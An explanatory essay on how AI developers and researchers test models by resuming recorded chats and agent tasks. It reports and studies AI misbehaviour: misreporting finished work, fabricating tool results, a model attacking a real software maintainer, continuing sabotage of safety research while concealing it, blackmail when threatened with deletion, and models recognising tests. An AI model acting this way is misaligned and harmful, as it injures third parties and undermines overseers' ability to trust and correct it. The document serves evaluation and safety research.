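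r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

The first bracket is the *prefix error*. Its two simulations use the same model and test environment and differ only in the source of the conversations. The second bracket is the *environment error*. Both of its rates come from GPT-5.4's own conversations, but one is from the simulation and the other is from real use.

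The two errors can cancel out. If the old conversations double the rate of some misbehaviour and the environment halves it, the forecast is exactly right even though both parts of the test are wrong. A good forecast for one release is therefore weak evidence that the next forecast will be good, unless the tester has checked the two errors separately.

For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast across the 20 categories would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the real product's, a mismatch they have since corrected. An environment that handled the browser differently could easily have affected calculator hacking, since that behaviour consists of using the browser.

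This result favors reusing old conversations. The prefix error includes the effects of GPT-5.2's replies, users' reactions to those replies, and any change in what people used ChatGPT for between the winter and March. Together, these changed no rate by more than a factor of about 2.5.

This result covers only one pair of closely related models, though. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 come from the same company and series and are only a few months apart, so GPT-5.2's replies probably look much like what GPT-5.4 would have written. The result doesn't show that a model would react as little to a history from a very different model, or to one that a tester had edited. Williams and colleagues warn against applying it to models that can do substantially new things.

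Regenerating one reply also misses problems that build up gradually. Suppose a new model agrees a little more with a user's delusion in each reply, and endorses it outright only after five such replies. If the old model never wrote replies like these, no recorded conversation leads to that point. After release, such conversations would appear in the new model's traffic and increase the prefix error, but by then users would already have had them. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments. That is reassuring about common problems in these models, but less so about rare ones.

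The age of the conversations also matters. For the typical category, rates varied more during a single model's deployment than between one model and the next. Changes to the system prompt (the company's standing instructions to the model) may explain some of this variation. Still, the variation suggests that testers should use the most recent conversations rather than sample from longer periods, as Williams and colleagues did.

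### Cancelling the environment error

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model in April, reports that the estimates sometimes had significant biases. By July, the company had changed how it used them. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the forecast compares two simulations. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that release, and GPT-5.5 both continue the same GPT-5.5 conversations in the same environment. If the environment halves both models' measured rates, the ratio between them is still correct.

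On this basis, OpenAI predicted 40% more disallowed sexual content and about 40% fewer harmful replies about mental health than with GPT-5.5. It tested each category at a significance threshold of 0.1 and did not correct for the number of categories, so one of these changes could well be due to chance.

The errors cancel only if the environment affects both models equally. If one model uses the browser for arithmetic and the other doesn't, a badly simulated browser changes only the first model's rate. The July document therefore also gives the environment error for GPT-5.5, which a developer can measure before releasing the next model. The median error was 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour, and several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be due to chance.

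There is no such check on the earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5. The simulation software had changed so much since April that OpenAI considered a fair comparison with the actual rates infeasible.

For longer conversations about self-harm, mental health and emotional dependence, OpenAI uses simulated users instead of recordings. A simulated user responds to what the model wrote, so its follow-ups fit, and graders look at every reply instead of only the last. As with reactive traffic in driving tests, the drawback is that a model of a person replaces the person. The simulated users are also deliberately difficult, so the results don't estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use.

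### Do old conversations give the test away?

Models behave differently when they recognise a test, so a simulation is useful only if it also looks like real use to the model. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each conversation afterwards and classified about 5% of both the real and the simulated ones as tests. For traditional tests, it mostly cited obvious signs in its reasoning, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests involved users trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

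A copy classifying a conversation may notice things the model ignored while replying. Williams and colleagues therefore also searched the model's own reasoning for two signs. One was an explicit statement that somebody was testing its alignment, which appeared in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2 to 26.8% of the alignment tests. The other was *metagaming*, meaning any reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the reply, which appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and in 0.84 to 76% of the traditional tests. On all three measures, the simulated rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the real one.

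In this experiment, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. The comparison shows that regenerating a reply doesn't look like a test to the model, but not whether a model notices that another model wrote its earlier replies. The GPT-5.4 forecasts provide some evidence on that, because GPT-5.4 was continuing conversations in which GPT-5.2 had written the earlier replies. GPT-5.4 mentioned being tested in 2.7 of every 100,000 simulated replies, against 2.2 in real use. At least for these two models, continuing another model's conversation didn't make such remarks noticeably more common, though a model could notice the difference without mentioning it.

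A low rate of suspicion isn't always a good sign. A commenter on Williams and colleagues' forum post observes that models often start wondering whether they are being tested when a tool fails or a file has changed unexpectedly. The commenter thinks this is why models voiced such suspicions less often in simulations without simulated tools than in real use. If so, the simulations left out too many of the problems that occur in real use, and may also have missed misbehaviour that tool failures provoke.

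### Conversations from 2023

Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried a public substitute called WildChat. It contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Users agreed to publication in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Sheahan and Carroll had five newer OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates in 19 categories with those in real use.

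The predictions were rough but informative. 95% were within a factor of 11 of the actual rate, so if the prediction was 10 cases per 100,000, the actual rate would usually be between about 1 and 110. Calculator hacking appeared in GPT-5.1's replies at close to its real rate, although the conversations were more than a year older than that behaviour. In a comparison limited to GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found that predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. Predictions from WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 64% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

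GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are much older than the tested models, but this only partly answers the objection that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are too similar. About 67% of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, so the new model's history contained at most one reply from the old model, and none if there was only one user message. Most of the sample therefore tests whether old questions are still useful and provides little evidence about long histories written by another model.

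Outsiders usually can't read a model's reasoning, but withholding it from the judge raised the average error for the misalignment categories only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. The error grew most for predictions of concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled. This is expected, since a judge who reads only a confident answer can't tell that the model had doubts.

Sheahan and Carroll also had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and asked GPT-5.4 to flag misaligned replies. For the 11 models with published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating difficult test conversations, the WildChat and Petri rankings were almost identical (a rank correlation of 0.97). This is surprising because Petri tests for serious problems such as deception and resistance to oversight, while WildChat consists mostly of everyday requests. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that WildChat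 may measure a general tendency that also matters in serious cases, or that common faults such as made-up facts may also determine Petri's overall score. In the second case, the agreement would be weak evidence about dangerous behaviour.

WildChat did worst in six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents: misrepresenting finished work, promising to work in the background, fabricating facts, lying about tools, calculator hacking and concealing uncertainty. They report errors about 37 times as large in these categories as in the others. That is hard to reconcile with the 3.6-fold average across all eight misalignment categories, which include these six. The two figures must use different averaging methods, and a few extreme misses probably account for much of the larger one.

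The results were poor because few people in 2023 were asking a chatbot to carry out long tasks with tools, and a model can't misreport the output of a tool it had no reason to use. OpenAI's simulations of coding agents start from recent work by its employees and use another model to imitate the tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports one such simulation with more than 54,000 tasks.

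## Can an agent's recorded task be resumed without its original files and tools?

A tester can resume most chats from the transcript alone, because a chat consists almost entirely of text. A task with tools also depends on files, databases, permissions and outside services, and the transcript shows only the parts that the recorded agent looked at. If the tester recreates the rest incorrectly, the new model continues from a transcript that doesn't match its environment.

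Suppose a coding agent is adding tax to a shop's invoices. It renames the function "price" to "net_price" in prices.py, and the editing tool confirms the save. A tester stops the recording there, gives the transcript to a new model and restores the project folder from its last *commit*, the latest version stored in the project's history. The agent had not committed its edit, so the restored file still contains the old name.

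The new model writes the invoice code, which calls "net_price", and the program crashes because no such function exists. A grader would probably conclude that the model had invented the function. If the model had instead told the user that the renaming was done, a grader who checked the folder would have marked that claim as false. In both cases, the test caused the error, because the model relied on a tool result that was true in the original episode.

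After a successful save, a file is practically never unchanged unless something else undid the edit, such as a colleague resetting the folder. A careful agent would notice this on opening the file again, but a tester who creates the situation by accident ends up measuring how often models reread files they have just edited. The opposite mistake, restoring the folder from the end of the recorded episode, makes the test too easy because the folder already contains the tax calculation and the new model can pass without doing anything.

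Permissions cause a similar problem. If the recorded agent's access key has since expired, the new model is denied access that the old one had. It may try to get around the denial, which would be real misbehaviour, but the test would provoke this far more often than ordinary use does.

### Restoring the surroundings

The easiest remedy is to store the recorded tool results and return them whenever the new model makes the same call. Every result is real, and the model can't damage anything. But the method fails at the first call that isn't in the recording. If each call has a 95% chance of a match, only 36% of runs get through 20 calls.

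Even a matching call can return the wrong result. Suppose the old agent ran the project's tests and two of them failed. The new model fixes the code and runs the same command, but it gets the same two failures because the stored results don't reflect its changes. Stored results are reliable only for things the agent can't change, such as the exchange rate on a past date.

A *snapshot* is a full copy of the machine at the moment of the cut. It would contain the renamed function even if the agent had not committed it, along with temporary files and installed programs. A tester can also start many runs from the same snapshot (*branching*) and count how often a model fails.

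However, someone must have taken the snapshot during the original episode, and it covers only the machine. If one branch refunds a customer through a live payment service, the next branch's local records will still show the payment, even though the service has already returned the money.

If only the starting folder survives, the tester can re-run the recorded actions up to the cut. In the invoice example, this repeats the edit, so "net_price" exists when the new model takes over. The tester can compare each new tool result with the recorded one, and the first mismatch shows where the reconstruction started to go wrong. A match is weaker evidence that the reconstruction is correct, because many commands return only confirmation that they finished.

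Re-running recorded commands fails when a command depends on the date, chance or the network. For example, a command to install the latest version of a program may fetch a different version today. Re-running also does not reproduce anything the user changed by hand between messages. It does repeat effects on the outside world, so a recorded email goes out again unless the tester disconnects the mail service.

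### A language model in place of the tools

A language model can also stand in for the tools by reading each call and writing a likely result. This works for calls nobody recorded and puts no real system at risk. But if there is no actual folder or database behind the results, the model has to keep track of every change itself, and over hundreds of calls it may describe the same file in two incompatible ways.

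Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 recorded trajectories from OpenAI employees' work with Codex, the company's coding agent. They gave the simulating model four kinds of help, some of which borrow from the other remedies:

1. It could read the original recording, so that identical calls could get identical results and similar calls could get adapted ones.
2. It had the project's code from the time of the recording in an isolated container, where it could run commands that needed no network or other outside state.
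3. It could search a database of tool calls and results from other conversations, to see what a particular tool's output normally looks like.
4. It had read-only access to network services, to find out what a call would probably have returned.

The original recording also lets the simulator reproduce outages and failed connections. This matters because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour, according to Williams and colleagues.

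They describe the restored code as the relevant commit plus any untracked files (files not in the project's history). Taken literally, that leaves out uncommitted changes to existing files, such as the renamed function, though the team may have restored those too.

A judge based on GPT-5.4 tested how realistic the simulated runs were. It saw the shared prefix and two versions of the final turn in random order, and had to pick the real one. GPT-5.4 had produced the recorded version with real tools. In the simulated version, GPT-5.5 did the work and GPT-5.4 simulated the tools. The judge mistook the simulated version for the real one in 11.6% of cases without the four kinds of help and in 49.5% with all four, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Each kind of help improved the result by itself, and the benefits appeared to add up.

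The two versions differed in the model as well as the tools, so the judge could have answered correctly just by recognising GPT-5.5's style. That makes the 49.5% more impressive. It also means poor tool results may not be the only reason for the low initial figure.

### What the judge could not check

The judge compared texts and never opened the folder. Suppose the new model changes some code and runs the project's 14 tests. Two would fail if actually run, but the simulator reports that all 14 passed, which is plausible because projects often pass their tests. The model then tells the user that everything works. A grader who reads the transcript would find the report honest, while one who runs the code would find it false. Neither result is much evidence about the model's honesty, because the false information came from the simulator.

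This can't happen when the simulator actually runs the tests in the container and passes on the output, provided the code was restored correctly. The risk is greatest for calls that need something outside the container, such as a company database. The sample also favours the method, because Williams and colleagues included only tasks for which they had the full state of the code.

The judge is also limited because it shares a base model with the simulator, so both may make the same mistakes about what a tool's output looks like. Agents also tuned the prompts for both over eight rounds, alternating between improving the simulator's success rate and strengthening the judge. A different judge might detect problems that this one was not tuned to detect.

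The judge can score near 50% even when the two kinds of run look different. If it is right in 90% of tasks with network access and 10% of tasks without it, and the two groups are equally large, its average is 50%. In the second group, it would be reliably detecting a difference but mistaking each kind of run for the other.

In a comparison more relevant to the simulation's purpose, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 redo its own recorded tasks with simulated tools. It misbehaved at rates similar to those in the real recordings. The rates could still match if errors in individual runs cancelled out. To test the simulated state directly, a tester could hide the recorded results of real tool calls from the simulator and compare its answers with them.

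### Borrowed first steps for base models

Sometimes a tester needs a recorded prefix because the model can't start the task without one. A *base model* has learned to continue text but has not yet been trained to follow instructions. Given an ordinary agent's instructions, it often writes commands in the wrong format or loses track of the task. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave base models the first three steps of another model's work on the same task and let them continue from there.

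The main tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source projects. Each step in the prefix consists of a thought, a command and its result. Qin and colleagues took these steps at random from recordings of three instruction-trained models (Kimi K2.5, GLM-5.2 and MiniMax M2.7), and gave every base model the same prefix for a given task. From the fourth step on, the test software ran the base model's own commands and added the real output to the transcript. The six base models they compared fixed between 7% and 38% of the bugs per attempt when run with SWE-agent, a standard set of agent software.

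The main worry is that the borrowed steps complete part of the task. Qin and colleagues checked this on 100 of the tasks, with three attempts at each. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

| Steps in the prefix | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | MiMo-V2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0 | 28.0 |
| 1 | 27.7 | 32.0 |
| 3 | 33.0 | 42.0 |

MiMo ranks first at every prefix length, so Qin and colleagues conclude that the prefix preserves the relative order of the models. But MiMo's lead grows from 4 points to 9, so the prefix helps one model more than the other. Two models with closer scores could easily swap ranks. The success rates also depend heavily on the prefix, so they measure how well a model continues a task that someone else has begun sensibly. Qin and colleagues stopped at three steps because some longer prefixes revealed parts of the solution.

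The source of the prefix made less difference. When GLM-5.3-Flash wrote a new set of three-step prefixes, the success rates rose by 1.0 points for Qwen and 2.3 for MiMo. With only 100 tasks, differences that small could be due to chance, but a larger effect could also have been missed. All the prefixes also came from capable agents, so the experiment doesn't show what happens if the first three steps lead to the wrong part of the code.

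Changing the agent software affected the ranking more than changing the prefix did. Across all 500 tasks, MiMo led Qwen 37.7% to 34.2% with SWE-agent, but Qwen led 39.2% to 37.5% with OpenHands.

The paper doesn't report whether the test software ran the three borrowed commands in the folder before the base model took over. This doesn't matter for commands that only list or read files. But if the software skipped a command that created a script to reproduce the bug, the transcript would mention a file that the folder lacks, and the base model would face the same problem as the new model in the invoice example. The prefix also includes at most 3,000 characters of each result, compared with 100,000 later on, so a base model may have to reopen a file that it has apparently just read.

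The outside world has also changed, because the fixes for these old bugs are now public. Qin and colleagues searched 24,000 runs for attempts to reach the internet and found 17 in which the model seemed to be looking for the solution, too few to affect the results noticeably.

The method is most useful for following a single model through its training. Qin and colleagues tested nine versions of their own base model, and its success rate rose from 10% to 27% during the training stage that first included agent transcripts. The prefix is itself an agent transcript, but familiarity with the format is unlikely to be the main reason for the increase, because 97% of the model's tool calls were already valid before this stage. The training texts also became four times as long in the same stage, so the addition of transcripts may not account for the whole increase.

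### Replaying a real incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, used a resumed task to investigate an incident. In July 2026, during AISI's tests of hacking skills, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted but treats the incident as serious. The model had described the maintainer as a simulated part of the exercise, which raised the question of whether it would have stopped if it had known the maintainer was real.

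In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) resumed a recorded task without its original files and tools by using *compaction*, a routine process in which software replaces a transcript with a summary when it becomes too long for the model. They summarised the incident's transcript up to just before a key step of the attack, edited the summary and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A language model without internet access simulated the tools, using information from the original transcripts.

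A summary is a good place to join fragments, because the tester can edit about a page of text without leaving contradictions in hundreds of earlier messages. The files and services are still only as accurate as the simulator makes them.

The researchers first removed wording that wrongly described real people as simulated. They then added between 0 and 16 clarifications, in steps of two, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the model was on the real internet. They did 25 runs at each number, with different random selections of clarifications. The experiment therefore varied one kind of information, but more than one fact.

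Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs with 16 clarifications, so the true rate under these conditions is at least 89%, at 95% confidence. In separate runs, the researchers stopped the task and asked the model directly. With only about four clarifications, it answered more than half the time that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. So the model could draw the right conclusion from the information it had, but this didn't change what it did.

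When the researchers added a section to the summary that explicitly told the model not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs, down from 25. Three is still alarming, but the drop shows that editing the summary could change the outcome, so the model was probably not ignoring the summary in the earlier runs.

The comparison therefore supports the causal claim that telling Mythos 5 its target was real, at this point in the task, did not stop it. It doesn't show that the same information would have failed to stop it earlier. The edited history contains clear evidence that the maintainer is real, followed by preparations for an attack on that maintainer. A model that had received this evidence at the beginning might never have made those preparations, and without them it could not have reached the edited situation by itself.

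The gap between answers and actions also appeared in other models, but its size depended on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether a real person would come to harm, six of the seven models in their main comparison often attacked despite answering yes. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in three. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, never continued the attack. The researchers think this may be partly because it more often suspected that its alignment was being tested.

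They left GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because it recognized the simulation too readily. In a second experiment, with 100 invented scenarios and simulated tools, 89% of its runs included a statement that the tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for every other model. This experiment used a different simulator from the one OpenAI had tested on its coding tasks, so these figures don't contradict the judge's 49.5%. They do show that simulated tools that pass as real with one model may not with another, so testers have to check realism again for each new model.

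The replay also can't show how often such attacks occur, because it began when the model was already about to carry out a step of the attack, and most runs of the original test never got that far. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions of some kind in 9 of 43 runs of AISI's original tests. In the 100 invented scenarios, which began with a summary of failed attempts at the task, it tried to deliver harmful code to an outside party in 60% of runs. The three experiments counted different things, but their starting points probably explain much of the difference in results.

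## What does a model's reaction to another model's past actions show?

When Järviniemi and colleagues resumed Mythos 5's attack, they gave the model an edited summary of its own earlier work. In a *continuation evaluation*, the history of bad actions usually comes from another model. The tester presents this history to the tested model as its own and observes whether the model continues the bad behavior or corrects it.

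Suppose a research agent is testing whether a new chatbot hides information from its users. The agent deletes the 40 questions on which the chatbot did worst and writes in its reasoning that nobody will check. A tester cuts the transcript there and gives it to a different model. That model can restore the questions and tell the user what happened, or it can report an excellent score.

UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (2026) describes a test of this kind on four Anthropic models. A separate model wrote realistic trajectories in which an agent sabotages safety research, and the researchers cut them at various points. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none.

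None of the four models sabotaged anything without such a history. In this part of the study, each model had to complete research tasks alone inside a fictional AI company. The 297 scenarios differed in the purpose of the research, the method, and whether the work threatened the tested model's continued operation. Language models graded the transcripts and flagged a few, but human reviewers found that these flags were errors.

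Mythos Preview was also more deceptive when it did continue. It planned sabotage in its reasoning while presenting its work as harmless in 65% of the cases where the history contained reasoning about sabotage, compared with 5 to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. UK AISI doesn't know why. Mythos Preview may have copied this concealment from the history, but that wouldn't explain why the other two models did so much less often.

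### Could the model have got there by itself?

UK AISI acknowledges that models may never encounter these situations in real use. If the tested model would never choose the actions in the prefix, it could not reach the situation on its own. Finding no sabotage in the unprompted test doesn't quite prove that the model would never choose them. If each scenario ran once, a model that sabotages 1% of such tasks would still have a 5% chance of sabotaging none of the 297.

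The continuation rate only measures what a model does once sabotage has begun, so it can't fill this gap. It may even underestimate how often a model would continue sabotage it began itself. If a hidden aim or a misunderstanding of the task led a model to delete the questions, that cause would probably still influence its next step. A model that finds the questions already deleted has no such reason to continue.

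UK AISI replies that agents can inherit work from other models. A company that uses several models may have one take over a task from another, and the new model should then notice and correct any sabotage. The history in such a test only has to be one that the two models could produce together, with the first acting before the handover and the second after it. But this still requires a first model that would sabotage research, and the unprompted tests found none.

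A model that continues sabotage may also be more likely to start it in situations that no test covers. UK AISI calls this relationship unclear. None of these four models started sabotage in the tests, so their results can't show whether models that continue it more often also start it more often.

### Taking over from a model that has lost its way

There is better evidence that inherited histories matter for less dramatic failures. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, had language models manage a simulated hedge fund. The instructions told the model to maximise profit, while messages from stakeholders urged it to protect the environment. *Goal drift* means moving away from the instructed goal, which the researchers measured as

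drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (B_goal − B_other) / B_total

where B_goal is the money in stocks that serve the goal, B_other the money in stocks that work against it, and B_total the whole budget. A fully invested fund with 70% of its money in the right stocks has a drift of 0.3.

The older GPT-4o-mini drifted over 30 steps, while the newer models hardly did. Menon and colleagues then gave the newer models the history of one run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and let them continue for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted further in the same direction. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before they answer usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered. All the models continued from the same run, so another history might have had a stronger or weaker effect.

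The new models inherited GPT-4o-mini's portfolio as well as its transcript. In a longer variant of the experiment, most of them put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the wrong ones. Suppose a fund has 80 units in the wrong stocks and the new model puts 10 units into the right ones in each of five quarters. Its drift is still 0.62, although every purchase was correct. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions cover the entire budget. A tester could find out how much of the drift comes from the transcript by giving a second group of models the same portfolio with a neutral list of holdings instead of the history.

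A model's own history can have a similar effect. In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 steps, and the researchers then edited its original instructions to ask for low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. This recombination is peculiar because the new instructions come before 15 steps that disobey them. A model could reasonably take those steps as evidence of what its user really wants.

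The effect was much weaker in a simulated emergency room, where only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably after taking over a history that had drifted under pressure. The instructions there were to put insured patients first, and drift meant treating the sickest first. A high drift score could well reflect good values in this case. The score therefore measures how closely a model follows its instructions, which is not always the same as behaving well.

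### Three reasons to stop

If a model restores the deleted questions in the chatbot example, there are at least three possible explanations:

- *Good values*: it objects to misleading people.
- *Recognition*: it notices that it didn't write the earlier steps, and disregards them.
- *Habit*: it goes back to what it normally does at this point in a task, which is to write an accurate report.

The most worrying explanation for a tester is that the model stops because it recognizes the earlier actions as another model's. A model that stops only for this reason would continue sabotage it had started itself. A model might also refuse because it objects to the research. Earlier Claude models often refused for this reason, but Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused the tasks in UK AISI's tests.

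Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, examined recognition with questions that have nothing to do with good or bad values. *Prefill awareness* is their name for a model's ability to tell its own past output from output that someone else inserted or edited. GPT-5 wrote 1,527 questions about harmless preferences, such as whether the model would choose a wildflower garden or a manicured lawn, each in seven wordings. The researchers kept only the questions that the tested model answered the same way all seven times, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5. They then inserted text in one of three places:

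1. *In the reasoning*: a few sentences of deliberation that break off in the middle of a sentence.
2. *At the start of the answer*: about 25 words in favour of one option, also unfinished.
3. *In an earlier turn*: a complete answer the model never gave, after which the user asks for a final decision.

Afterwards, the model was asked whether it had written all the earlier text itself, and answering no counted as *detection*. *Resistance*, measured separately, meant that the model's final choice differed from the one in the inserted text.

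When inserted text argued against its usual preference, Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the insertions, and it detected the fewest in earlier turns. It never mistook its own text for an insertion. These figures are for a question that required an immediate answer. The model usually did much better when it could reason first or got a fuller explanation of how such insertions work.

Detection and resistance often occurred separately. In one case, the inserted turn favoured the lawn, and Opus 4.5 switched to the wildflower garden. It mistook the inserted answer for its own, explaining that its first answer had leaned towards what people conventionally value. Across all models and types of insertion, detection and resistance were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.08).

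Detection and resistance were more closely linked for some insertions than for others. The published percentages imply that Opus 4.5 resisted about a fifth of insertions at the start of an answer, whether or not it later detected them. For insertions in its reasoning, it resisted about two-thirds of those it detected and 40% of the rest. This difference doesn't prove that recognition causes resistance, because the model was asked about authorship afterwards. A model that has just contradicted the inserted text has an additional clue that it didn't write it. Opus 4.5 cited such a contradiction in half of its explanations for detecting a false earlier turn.

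### Style and habit

To separate recognition from habit, Wang and colleagues independently varied the inserted argument's direction and style. Each text argued for or against the tested model's usual preference. The tested model wrote each text on request, and other models rephrased it without changing the argument.

In this experiment, Opus 4.5 detected foreign text mainly by its style, but resisted it, by departing from it, mainly because it preferred the other option. Another model's style multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7, while the text's direction (whether it argued against Opus 4.5's preference) multiplied them by 1.7. Direction multiplied the odds of resistance by 32, and style had no clear effect on them. Direction was also the main influence on resistance in the other seven models. Detection varied more between models. Gemini 3 Flash responded to direction and not to style,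 and four models almost never detected foreign text.

Opus 4.5 also resisted more often on questions where its preference was more stable, but it didn't detect insertions on those questions more often, which fits habit much better than recognition.

Wang and colleagues repeated the test with 331 moral questions and statements about a model's own aims, such as whether gaining power is its highest priority. Resistance to inserted reasoning rose from 49% to 87%, while detection fell almost to chance. Opus 4.5 almost never identified the inserted text as not its own. When it objected openly, it called the question leading or said it had overthought its previous answer.

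That result is encouraging for continuation evaluations because it shows that a model can reject harmful text without recognising an insertion. However, Opus 4.5 never gives the inserted answers, so it may have rejected them out of habit rather than because of its values. The result also concerns only opinions, and a model that rejects a harmful opinion may still continue a harmful task.

### What gives an insertion away

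Claude models rely heavily on style to detect inserted text, so better imitation can hide an insertion from them. When Wang and colleagues showed the writer of the inserted text five genuine answers from the tested model, Opus 4.5's detection rate fell from 34% to 6% for reasoning, from 35% to zero for the start of an answer, and from 9% to zero for earlier turns. Resistance fell by less. Style hardly helps some other models detect insertions. When the inserted text was in pirate dialect, Opus 4.5 detected it 93% of the time and Qwen3-coder 0.1%.

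In longer transcripts, some models also judged authorship by whether the work had succeeded. Wang and colleagues had six models fix software bugs, then asked each about its own and the others' transcripts. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim a transcript as their own if the fix had worked. Gemini claimed to remember the whole thought process behind a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model may therefore not recognize a history of failed or shameful actions as its own, even if it wrote it.

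The test software sometimes revealed that messages had been inserted. When the researchers reloaded GPT-5.2's messages, the software added tags containing an encoded message number, which were hidden on screen but included in the text sent to the tested model. Opus 4.5 cited these tags as evidence that the messages weren't its own. In ordinary chats, it attributed the messages to someone else 34% of the time with the tags and 10% of the time after they were removed. In coding transcripts, removing the tags raised the rate slightly, but each group had only 47 transcripts. A tester can find such tags only by inspecting the exact text that the software sends to the model.

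Opus 4.5 was good at recognising another model's coding work but close to chance on chats, while GPT-5.2 had the opposite pattern. Rewording the question could also turn a good result into a poor one, so prefill awareness is hard to summarise in one number.

Models rarely mention an insertion unless someone asks. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced one of the assistant's turns in each of 198 conversations and showed the results to 14 models. When Opus 4.6 rated how suspicious the turns were, it rated a replaced turn higher than an original one about 80% of the time. But when the models only had to continue the conversation, each mentioned tampering in less than 1% of cases.

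One of these conversations was about coping with a Holocaust denier, and one turn had been replaced with an apology for knowing nothing about a software tool called LangChain. Claude Sonnet 4 put the probability of tampering at 100% when asked, but when it only had to continue the conversation, it returned to the original subject without mentioning the apology. A model's failure to object is therefore weak evidence that it took an inserted history as genuine.

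### Disowning a history of bad actions

Wang and colleagues also ran their own continuation evaluation on 500 artificial transcripts in which agents sabotage research, read data without permission or copy a model's internal parameters to an outside server. They cut each transcript before a message late in the misconduct and had the tested model write the next one. GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the misconduct in about 94% of cases, compared with about 58% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. In about 48% of cases, Opus 4.5 said openly that the earlier actions were wrong. Most other models did so in less than 10%.

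When the researchers then asked Opus 4.5 who had written the earlier messages, it answered "not me" for 88% of the transcripts. If it recognised this as often before it replied, its good behaviour may not show how it would treat its own misconduct. Wang and colleagues point out that a badly intentioned model can pass such a test reliably only if it can tell invented misconduct from its own, so that it corrects the invented misconduct without ever accidentally exposing its own.

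But the 88% figure has no control showing how often Opus 4.5 wrongly disowns its own serious misconduct. Measuring that would require transcripts of Opus 4.5 committing serious misconduct, which are hard to obtain. If it also disowned 80% of those, it would be right about 88% of the transcripts it didn't produce and 20% of its own, an average of 54%, which is hardly better than guessing.

This is a real possibility. On the coding tasks, the newer Opus 4.6 disowned nearly all of other models' transcripts, but also most of its own successful ones. Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms on harmless preferences, but that doesn't rule this out, because a model that has just declined to steal data has an obvious reason to deny having started.

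Researchers could now run a control with Mythos 5 by asking it about the transcripts of the attack it carried out and comparing its answers with those it gives about similar attacks by other models.

### Edited and resampled reasoning

Experiments on a model's private reasoning show that text can fail to influence a model even if the same model wrote it. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) used a scenario in which an AI office assistant learns that the company will delete it that afternoon and that the executive responsible is having an affair. Some models respond with blackmail. The researchers took reasoning that had led to blackmail, inserted a sentence expressing doubt, ethical concern or something similar, and let the model continue. They did the same with a scenario about whistleblowing.

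Macar and colleagues wrote some of the inserted sentences by hand and took others from different models or from other runs of the same model. They got the rest by *resampling*, which meant having the model continue its reasoning many times from the chosen point and picking a sentence with the intended meaning. They call only the resampled sentences on-policy, a strict definition that requires that the model could plausibly have written the sentence at that point.

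Sentences from the first three sources had almost no effect on how often the model blackmailed or blew the whistle. Resampled sentences had a much larger effect, and for some kinds of sentence the behaviour disappeared. The table shows how the model responded immediately after the insertion, as a percentage of cases. In the remaining cases, the model acknowledged the sentence without changing its plan.

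| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: new plan | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: new plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5 | 64.7 | 14.0 | 78.5 |
| Another model | 26.1 | 64.2 | 25.7 | 70.5 |
| Same model, another run | 27.6 | 62.0 | 17.8 | 77.8 |
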